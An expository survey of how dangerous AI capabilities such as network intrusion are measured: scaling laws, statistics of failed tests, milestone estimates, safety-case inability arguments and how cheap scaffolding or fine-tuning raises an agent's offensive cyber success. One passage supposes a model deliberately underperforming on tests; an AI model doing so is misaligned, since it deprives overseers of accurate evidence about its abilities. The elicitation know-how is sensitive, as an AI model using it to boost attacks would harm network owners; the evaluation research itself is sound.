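# Scaling laws for dangerous AI capabilities: from yes-or-no tests to measured relations

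## Background: dangerous-capability tests and what a scaling law is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests an AI model's ability to do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to build a biological weapon or manipulating people. A scaling law is a simple formula that links a model's performance to a resource, usually computing power, and predicts results beyond the data used to fit it. The two ideas developed separately. Researchers found scaling laws while studying how well language models predict text. Companies and governments began testing for dangerous capabilities around 2023, and at first they mostly checked whether a model could do a given thing at all. Evaluators now also plot dangerous capabilities against computing power, but how far to trust these curves is an open question.

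### What a dangerous-capability test looks like

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The evaluators give the model access to the network, tell it to attack, and count how many steps it completes before it finishes or runs out of budget. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

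The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, and made no claim about well-defended ones. The same ten attempts yield an existence result (a model can finish this attack), a success rate of 30%, and a measure of partial progress (the step count). The success rate and step count can be plotted on a graph and can increase gradually, unlike a yes-or-no result.

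Smaller tests isolate single skills. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, separated tests of this kind from alignment evaluations, which ask whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. They list nine dangerous capabilities. Some are plainly offensive, such as cyber-offence, persuasion and weapons acquisition. Others, such as situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it), would mainly help a model escape human oversight. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank,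 points out that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if it obeys a malicious user. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so a capability test needs a version from which the developer has removed the refusals.

Developers run these tests to decide whether to continue a training run, whether and how to release a model, and how tightly to guard it against theft. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to delay a planned run, or pause one under way, if the results were worrying enough. Governments want an independent view of what companies are building, and increasingly need one to apply their own rules. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the Act leaves technical experts to decide what that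 phrase covers.

### How the demand for measured relations arose

Developers cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists, so Shevlane and colleagues proposed that they first evaluate weaker models and use the results to try to forecast those of the planned training run. Pass-or-fail results are not enough for this, so they asked for tests that span a wide range of difficulty and, where practical, give a quantitative score. Researchers could then see a capability approaching a danger threshold before it gets there. Shevlane and colleagues also recognized the main obstacle, which is that some abilities emerge only at larger scale and others get worse before they get better, so small models may give no useful warning.

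In 2023 evaluators worked in two different ways. Some ran automated benchmarks, which cost little, give a number quickly and work on many models, so researchers can fit a scaling law to the results. Others spent months probing a single model by hand to judge whether it was dangerous. ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, used this manual approach. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, it tested both for self-proliferation, the ability to spread copies of themselves and acquire resources. Manual probing comes closer to the question a developer needs to answer, but it is expensive, depends on the evaluators' judgement and yields only one data point per campaign. Benchmarks yield many data points, but these often measure a precursor of the dangerous ability instead of the ability itself. Much of the later work on measured relations is an attempt to combine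 the realism of manual probing with the larger amount of data that benchmarks provide.

In *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, turned the complaint into a research programme. It cited a finding that trivial changes to a prompt's format had moved the scores of open models by up to 76 percentage points, and argued that a field with errors that large could not yet support legislation or costly decisions not to release a model. Apollo left open whether researchers could make systematic statements, "akin to scaling laws", about the differences between methods of drawing out an ability. It also suggested reporting how much computation it takes to produce a behaviour for the first time, and said a mature field should know how accurately tests of current systems predict future ones.

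Government evaluators took up part of this agenda. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series included a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) went further, treating a model's capability as a curve over the amount of computation it is allowed to use on a task, with any single score as one point on that curve.

### The resources and their units

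Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By this estimate, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

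Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to work on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens and limit it with a token budget. For The Last Ones, AISI set the budget at 100 million tokens. The model uses those tokens inside a scaffold, which is software that provides tools, memory and a loop in which the model can act, look at the result and act again.

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training on examples (fine-tuning). It is the hardest of these quantities to plot because researchers haven't agreed on a unit for it. Apollo Research suggested measuring it in FLOP.

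### Three shapes of curve

The original scaling laws are power laws, and they describe loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss measures how badly it predicts: it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a developer spends training compute $C$ in the best way, the loss follows

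$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

It cannot hold forever, since some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the Chinchilla model, added a floor for this. When the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, its formula reduces to

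$$L(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, and $aC^{-\alpha}$ is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and gives $E$ = 1.69 and $\alpha$ ≈ 0.154 for Chinchilla. With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.70.

The figures 0.89 and 0.70 are consistent because the first applies to the total loss and the second only to the reducible part. Take a model with a loss of 2.69, of which 1.69 is irreducible and 1.00 reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible part to 0.70 and the total to 2.39, which is 0.89 times 2.69. The two formulas agree almost exactly over one tenfold step, so data from a narrow range of compute could not distinguish them. Over a millionfold increase, the formula with a floor gives a loss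 of 1.81, while the formula without one gives 1.35, which is below the floor of 1.69.

Scores on tasks often follow a log-linear relation instead:

$$S = b + m\log_{10}R$$

The score $S$ rises by a constant amount $m$ each time the resource $R$ grows tenfold. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of tasks with one million tokens and gains ten percentage points per tenfold increase. It then needs 10 million tokens to reach 30% and 100 million to reach 40%. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the relation can hold over only part of the range of $R$.

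The S-shaped or logistic curve has the limits built in. With $x = \log_{10}R$, the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

where $x_0$ marks the point at which the model succeeds half the time and $k$ sets the steepness. The curve stays near zero, climbs, and flattens near one; some versions flatten at a lower ceiling. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a curve of this family to relate training compute to the best benchmark score that developers can expect after further training. When its authors split the models by date, the fitted boundary stayed comparatively stable for four of six tasks.

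The table follows each shape through a thousandfold increase in the resource, with invented starting values.

| Shape | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law: reducible loss, α = 0.154 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Log-linear: success rate, 10 points per tenfold | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Logistic: success rate, k = 2, midpoint at ×100 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

An evaluator who had only the first two logistic values, 2% and 12%, might reasonably draw a straight line through them and forecast 22% for the next tenfold step. The true value is 50%, and underestimating a hazardous ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

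### Four marks of a law

A formula with enough adjustable constants will fit almost any set of points. A law differs from a fitted line in four ways: it predicts cases outside the fitted data, it still holds when the test protocol changes, it has a stated uncertainty, and there is some explanation of why it holds.

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues that researchers should test scaling laws by extrapolation, not just report the best-fitting constants. A law can fit closely and still have systematic errors. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a single power law accounted for 99.7% of the variation in loss across a set of training runs, but it gave losses that were systematically too low for small runs and too high for large ones. Scaling laws for loss have also passed much harder tests. In the best-known one, described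 in the same paper, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Scaling laws are less reliable for predicting performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance fell as models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. These were ordinary benchmarks from a single project, so the 39% is weak evidence of how often cyber or biology tasks would improve predictably. But the result does mean that evaluators need to show that performance is predictable for each task. In cyber, AISI fitted a trend to the length of tasks that models can complete, then reported in May 2026 that two newer models, Mythos Preview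 and GPT-5.5, had significantly outperformed it. The institute could not yet tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

A scaling law should keep the shape and slope of its curve when the test protocol changes, but it would be too strict to require every constant to stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues say that $C_c$ depends on the vocabulary and tokenization and has no fundamental meaning. When they tested their models on other kinds of text, the loss differed from the loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, and the two improved together.

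Trends in task scores often depend on the details of training and testing. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared some training text and test tasks but differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. On a test of common-sense questions, one project's scores rose and fell with scale while the other's followed a clean trend. AISI's estimate of the past year's progress on cyber tasks was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Anyone making a claim about the speed of cyber progress therefore has to state the token budget or, better, include it as a variable in the formula.

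*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) is a good example of a scaling law reported with its uncertainty. Its preregistered analysis estimates how much compute a developer must spend on defensive training to make text classifiers of different sizes equally robust. That compute grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. An interval that looks tolerable for the exponent becomes very wide over the range people want to forecast. A model ten times larger needs about 4 times the defence compute, with an interval from 2.6 to 6. For a model a thousand times larger, the interval runs from 18 to roughly 220 times.

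Such intervals have been rare. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises earlier extrapolation methods for not estimating uncertainty, and *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many left out details needed for replication. An interval can also be too narrow, because it is usually calculated as if the chosen formula were correct. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* fitted one set of runs several times, changing only the upper limit allowed for the floor, and the exponent moved from 0.048 to 0.074.

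**An explanation of why it holds** is the mark of a scaling law that a curve can most easily do without. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which all began as regularities in data and were explained later. A missing explanation therefore counts against a curve much less than a failed prediction does.

An explanation is still useful because we can use it to predict which changes should break the relation. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) derives power laws from general assumptions and, in one regime, ties the exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways the examples vary. In its experiments, switching to a different dataset or adding noise to the inputs changed the exponent a lot, but merging the categories the network had to predict did not.

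Without such an explanation, the only guide to where a curve holds is the range someone has already checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as empirical regularities that may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience. Researchers are further from a theory of dangerous capabilities than from a theory of loss. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a smooth average can hide rare but severe failures. A theory that explains the average may not explain when a model will first complete all 32 steps of an attack.

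## What a yes-or-no test can and cannot show

An existence test is an evaluation with a yes-or-no result. The evaluator fixes the model, task, scaffold, token budget and rule for counting a success, then runs the model $n$ times. The result is yes if at least one attempt succeeds and no otherwise.

A yes is much stronger evidence than a no. Let $p(s,t)$ be the probability that the model succeeds at task $t$ in setup $s$, where the setup includes the prompts, tools, scaffold and budget. Unless the grader made a mistake, one success proves that $p(s,t)$ is above zero for the setup and task tested. To call the model harmless, a developer must show that $p(s,t)$ is negligible for every dangerous task and every setup that a real attacker could assemble, but a run of failures is evidence about only one setup and one task.

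*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because a model that fails a test may pass it with a better scaffold or further training. The paper's example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

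Even a yes leaves the success rate uncertain. One success in 30 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 0.1% to 17%. A yes also holds only for the conditions of the test, such as the lack of active defenders on AISI's simulated network.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ attempts fail is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that the failures leave open at 95% confidence, set this expression to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

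$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 attempts, $p_{\max}$ is 9.5%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be less than 5%. For large $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three, so an evaluator has to double the attempts to halve the limit.

The same equation gives the number of attempts that an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success:

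$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a true rate of 1% the answer is 299.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | below 0.01% |

A small test can miss an ability even when the model succeeds fairly often. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts on AISI's simulated network. If that is its true success rate, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

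Rare successes on long tasks are much harder to measure. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, point out that if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so repeating the task is impractical when success is rare and each run is long. Yet a success rate too low for an evaluator to detect may be high enough for an attacker. An attacker who can make 500 attempts at a success rate of 1% has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

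The calculation also depends on what the evaluator repeated. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes an instance (a specific task) from a sample (a single attempt at it). Thirty failed samples of one instance put an upper bound on the success rate for that instance only. One failed sample on each of 30 instances puts an upper bound on the average success rate across the population they were drawn from, but the model might still succeed every time on one task in twenty. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If a misconfigured tool makes the task impossible, 30 failures count as only one observation.

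### Partial progress as evidence

Evaluators at Google DeepMind were already working on the problem of rare successes when they tested the first Gemini models. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, which is a model's ability to reason about its own situation and change it. Google's earlier report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), summarised tests in similar areas, partly in graded terms. The stronger models solved entry-level capture-the-flag challenges, but all of them struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. The agents were not close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks.

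To say how close a model is, an evaluator has to measure something other than complete success. Phuong and colleagues divided long tasks into milestones that the model had to pass in order. For setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the milestones were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The evaluators started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, ran it several times there, and multiplied the results:

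$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

Testing each milestone separately takes far fewer runs than testing the whole task. Suppose a task has four milestones and the model passes each one 10% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, so an evaluator would need about 30,000 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Testing by milestone would take 29 runs each, or 116 in total, for the same chance of seeing a success at any given milestone.

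Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone of a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Starting from a prior that treated all success rates as equally likely, Phuong and colleagues estimated a 97.5% probability that the models would complete the whole task less than once in 2,700 attempts. If the task had not been divided into milestones, ten failures would have given an upper bound of 28% on the success rate, with the same prior and probability.

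Phuong and colleagues also went beyond pass or fail by measuring how much help a model needed with milestones it could not pass. The model proposed several next actions, ranked by the probability it gave to each, and a human expert picked the first one that looked like progress. Picking the action at rank $i$ counted as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, so the top choice added 1 bit and the second 2.6. If the total falls from one model to the next, evaluators can see that models are getting closer to succeeding before any of them has.

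The probabilities these methods produce are less trustworthy than the idea behind them. Højmark and colleagues ran ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. When they counted a full run as successful only if the model had passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimate agreed with the true rate on nine tasks. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, as a real attacker would, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven tasks. The estimates were consistently too low because models had reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the milestone method, so the bias is probably larger on open-ended ones.

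The expert method performed worse. It counts at least one bit for every step, however easy, so it estimates a success rate of about one in a million for a 20-step task even if the expert accepts the model's first choice every time.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) returns to the "Implement paper" failures to examine what such a record implies about an attacker who tries many times. It finds that the answer depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. Ten failures per milestone support that statement for up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

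The second case will often be more realistic, since an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step goes wrong. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures in the first case but 16 million in the second. Both figures assume that the model does no better from the states it reaches by itself than from the states the evaluators prepared, which the test does not check.

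### From failed tests to a claim of safety

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it failed the dangerous-capability tests. In the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, this is called an inability argument. Besides enough attempts, it needs four premises:

1. Every route to the harm requires at least one of the tasks that the model failed.
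2. The evaluators drew out as much ability as a real attacker could.
3. The model was trying to succeed.
4. Nothing that happens after the test will raise the model's ability.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed that regulators make developers publish and defend assumptions of this kind, with outside experts reviewing the defence, and that development be halted if the defence is inadequate. It judged that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions well.

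Evaluators can't safely check whether a model can help build a weapon, so they test a harmless proxy task instead. The first premise is that the proxy is necessary for the harm, though it need not be sufficient. Otherwise, failing the proxy doesn't rule out the harm. This favours easy proxies. A model that fails at something basic that every attack requires cannot carry out any of those attacks, but one that fails at something harder than the real attack might still be able to carry out the attack.

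*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this logic to cyber attacks. It starts with the least demanding attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. In one scenario, a model raises a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tests are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, and the pass marks should come from the scores of real people at each skill level. Goemans and colleagues note that the argument could fail if evaluators under commercial pressure pick tasks that the model does badly, or if scores on separate tasks miss what it can do by combining skills.

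Evaluators can't write a proxy for an attack that no one has imagined. Goemans and colleagues leave novel attacks out of their tests and rely on monitoring after release, though they concede that harm could occur before the monitors can react. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could in principle cover human misuse if they understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify assuming such understanding for a model acting on its own, which might take routes that people don't think of. The milestone experiments give this worry some small-scale support, because the models of 2024 often reached the answer another way, even on tasks chosen for their fixed order.

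The amount of elicitation the second premise requires depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for threats from unsophisticated people. For the most capable attackers, they want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until spurious failures stop and the gains become small. Even then, a state that can train the model on a private database of software vulnerabilities may get more out of it than the evaluators did.

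Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators an advantage over attackers instead of matching every attacker. The evaluators would work with a version of the model that has no safety training and could fine-tune it, while the public would get only monitored access. But if someone steals the model's weights (its trained parameters), or the developer publishes them, attackers can do everything the evaluators did. So how much we can conclude from a model failing the test depends partly on how well the company guards its servers.

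If a model deliberately performed below its ability, the third premise would be false, and evaluators could not tell from the failures alone whether the model lacked the ability.

The fourth premise gets weaker with time. *Safety Cases* (2024) imagines a model that cannot develop a biological weapon at release but later works out the missing steps by learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Users may also find a better scaffold or pay for a larger token budget. A developer that keeps control of the weights can test the model again and withdraw it if the result changes. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the model, so the original argument has to account for future improvements.

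An inability argument works only if all four premises are true. If we are 90% confident in each and treat them as independent, our confidence in the conclusion is only 66%. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as true if the evidence supports it, and they suggest that later versions assign probabilities to the claims.

Failed tests can still be useful evidence. *Safety Cases* gives GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that judgement rests on how far its abilities fall short. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures proves an upper bound, but they go too far in denying that failures can be strong evidence. When a model fails even the easiest version of a task, the premises about elicitation and later improvement can be quite wrong without changing the conclusion, whereas a small error in either premise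 is enough to overturn it when the model only narrowly fails the actual task.

### When a yes is enough

Existence tests are useful because a single success is enough for many decisions. They can be short, because the evaluator can stop at the first success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will need three or four attempts on average. The result doesn't depend on a fitted curve or a statistical model, and a sceptic can read the record of what the model did. Companies can apply such results directly to their capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain things. Barnett and Thiergart have doubts about failed tests, but they value successful ones as shared evidence for governance decisions. They recommend that developers commit in advance to stop at conservative red lines.

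A yes also ends the inability argument for that task. After AISI's test, nobody can argue that Claude Mythos Preview is unable to take over a network like the simulated one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects that if capabilities keep advancing, inability arguments will generally stop working, and developers will have to argue instead that a dangerous ability will not lead to unacceptable harm.

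In practice, people can dispute even a clear success. Barnett and Thiergart expect developers to face pressure to make a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify stopping a training run. A commitment made before the test makes that argument harder to sustain.

The more serious objection is that a yes-or-no test turns positive late. If three generations of a model have true success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and each is tested with 30 attempts, the chances of seeing at least one success are 3%, 26% and 96%. The most likely sequence of results is no, no, yes, even though the success rate grew tenfold each time. After the second no, the developer would have no reason to expect that the next model was almost certain to succeed at least once. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a positive result as the latest point at which someone must act, and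 warn against waiting for it.

Developers can try to get earlier warning by testing for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor appears first and the gap between the two is wider than the interval between tests. If a developer tests each time training compute grows fourfold, it might not detect the precursor until compute is almost four times the level at which the precursor appeared. In that case, the developer has time to respond only if the dangerous ability needs more than four times that level. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart reported that no method existed for predicting whether there would be such a gap or how large it would be.

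A "no" also doesn't measure how far the model is from danger. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 21% chance of failing all 30 attempts, which would make it look the same as a model that could never succeed. *Safety Cases* proposes that developers establish a margin of safety by testing components and easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can manage and the real task. But ranking tasks by difficulty does not show how wide the margin is. To measure it, evaluators need a scale of difficulty with units, and to estimate how long it will last, they need to know how fast models are improving on that scale.

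## How elicitation effort changes the measured ability

A model can get closer to a dangerous ability without any change to the model, because someone finds a better way to use it. GPT-4 Turbo scored much higher with Project Naptime's scaffold, which revealed an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test measured and what stronger elicitation would have shown. A developer who had estimated a margin of safety from the lower score would have badly overestimated it.

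### Three senses of capability

The word "capability" can refer to what a model does by default, to what it does after a stated effort to draw the ability out, or to what it could do after any effort that an attacker could feasibly make. Let $A(e)$ be the highest success rate that evaluators reach on a task with effort $e$. If one test uses effort $e_1$ and a stronger one uses $e_2$, the elicitation gap of the first test is

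$$G = A(e_2) - A(e_1)$$

Evaluators can measure $A(e)$ only for an effort they have made. A default score is the score for a small effort, because someone chose the prompt, the answer format and the tools. To find out what ordinary users get, an evaluator would have to average over all the ways those users write prompts. No test directly measures the highest ability that any feasible effort could elicit, because nobody has tried most of the possible prompts, scaffolds and training runs.

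Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply much of the ability. This definition leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, so it suits a model that people can reach only through a company's servers. Someone who holds the weights can do more than prompt it, so when evaluators call an effort feasible, they have to say for whom.

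### Kinds of effort and their units

Besides giving the model a larger token budget, evaluators can put in effort of four kinds.

| Kind of effort | What it changes | What it mainly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and worked examples | The text the model reads | Person-hours, number of examples |
| Tools and scaffolds | The software around the model | Person-hours of programming |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Training examples, GPU-hours |
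| Self-improvement loops | Any of these, with the model proposing changes or supplying training data | GPU-hours |

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two approaches that evaluators often choose between. They can prompt and scaffold a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or they can fine-tune the model for the dangerous task being tested. Prompting is convenient because evaluators can use the same version for many tests, whereas they have to repeat fine-tuning for each ability.

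*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures fine-tuning by the number of parameters that the training may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A logistic curve fitted the relation across task formats, model sizes and model families. This is a capability curve for elicitation, but it does not measure what an attacker would spend on data and computing time. A run that trains 100 parameters still has to pass every example through the whole model.

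### The compute-equivalent gain

To compare such different kinds of effort, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed the benefit of each in training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

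1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

In one example, a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters wrote 100 candidate solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a copy fine-tuned to judge solutions picked the one it rated highest. The pair outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained to answer directly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is more than 26. Training the judge took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before.

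That comparison gives only a lower bound. With a log-linear relation between score and training compute, one can estimate the value itself:

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta S/m}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the improvement in score and $m$ is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in training compute. In another example, a model with 200 times the compute scored 72% instead of 52%, which makes $m$ about 8.7 points. Training the judge on individual reasoning steps, and not just on final answers, added 8 points, so the CEG is $10^{8/8.7}$, or about 8. The fine-tuning took only 0.001% of the original training compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps. At five seconds a step, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, which the compute figures don't include.

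The CEG can mislead when extra training compute barely improves the score, because $m$ is then close to zero and even a modest improvement from the enhancement gives an enormous CEG. For one set of hard mathematics problems, the log-linear estimate was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues doubted that such values were right. The CEG has no meaning when no model could do the task without the enhancement. This is true of many of the tasks that matter most for safety. For example, a model without tools can't break into a network, however much compute went into training it. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead.

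Most of the enhancements in the survey had a CEG above 5, and several were above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The CEG varied greatly between tasks. Adding worked examples to the prompt had a CEG of more than 26 on one language benchmark and about 2 on two others. Learning to use several tools gave one model a CEG of more than 20 on factual questions but no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

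Evaluators shouldn't apply these values to current models. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in data from newer models than in the original experiments. Those experiments had compared models in the PaLM family, and the largest had too little training for its size, which inflated the estimates. Developers also now train models to follow instructions and reason at length before release, so asking for step-by-step reasoning adds much less than it did in 2022. The gains from several enhancements probably don't multiply, because each leaves less for the next to improve. The finding that seems most likely to last is that enhancing a finished model costs less than training one, so many more people can afford to do it.

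### What an attacker can gain with eight GPU-hours

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, fixed the budget and asked how much an attacker could improve a cyber agent with it. Their attacker has an open model and 8 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, which would cost less than $36. The attacker gets no help from experts or stronger models, and can improve the agent in five ways:

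- **Repeated attempts:** the agent starts the task again after a failure.
- **Longer attempts:** the agent may take more rounds of action before it has to stop.
- **Prompt refinement:** the model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes advice for the next one.
- **Self-training:** the attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
- **Workflow refinement:** the model rewrites part of its scaffold, and the attacker keeps the version that does best on practice tasks.

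An attacker can make repeated attempts and refine the prompt only in an environment they can reset, such as a program file on their own computer. A live system may lock an account after several failed logins, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand and may get only one attempt.

Wei and colleagues tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model made for programming. They took 90 solvable capture-the-flag challenges from InterCode CTF, a set drawn from a competition for high-school students, and used 54 for practice and 36 for the test. With 20 rounds and a single attempt, the agent solved 58% of the test challenges on average.

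Eight GPU-hours allowed up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each, or 5 attempts of 50 rounds. With prompt refinement, the same budget was enough for at most 15 attempts, because the model also had to write the advice. Self-training used 7.1 GPU-hours, including one pass through the test. Each cycle of workflow refinement took about 2 GPU-hours.

Prompt refinement, the best method, improved on the baseline by more than 40%, which puts the success rate above 81%. It also did better than repeated attempts without refinement. However, the 40% compares many attempts with one, so part of the gain comes from repetition alone. When the attacker had only one attempt, extending runs past 40 rounds did not help, and the methods that improve the agent beforehand used up most of the budget.

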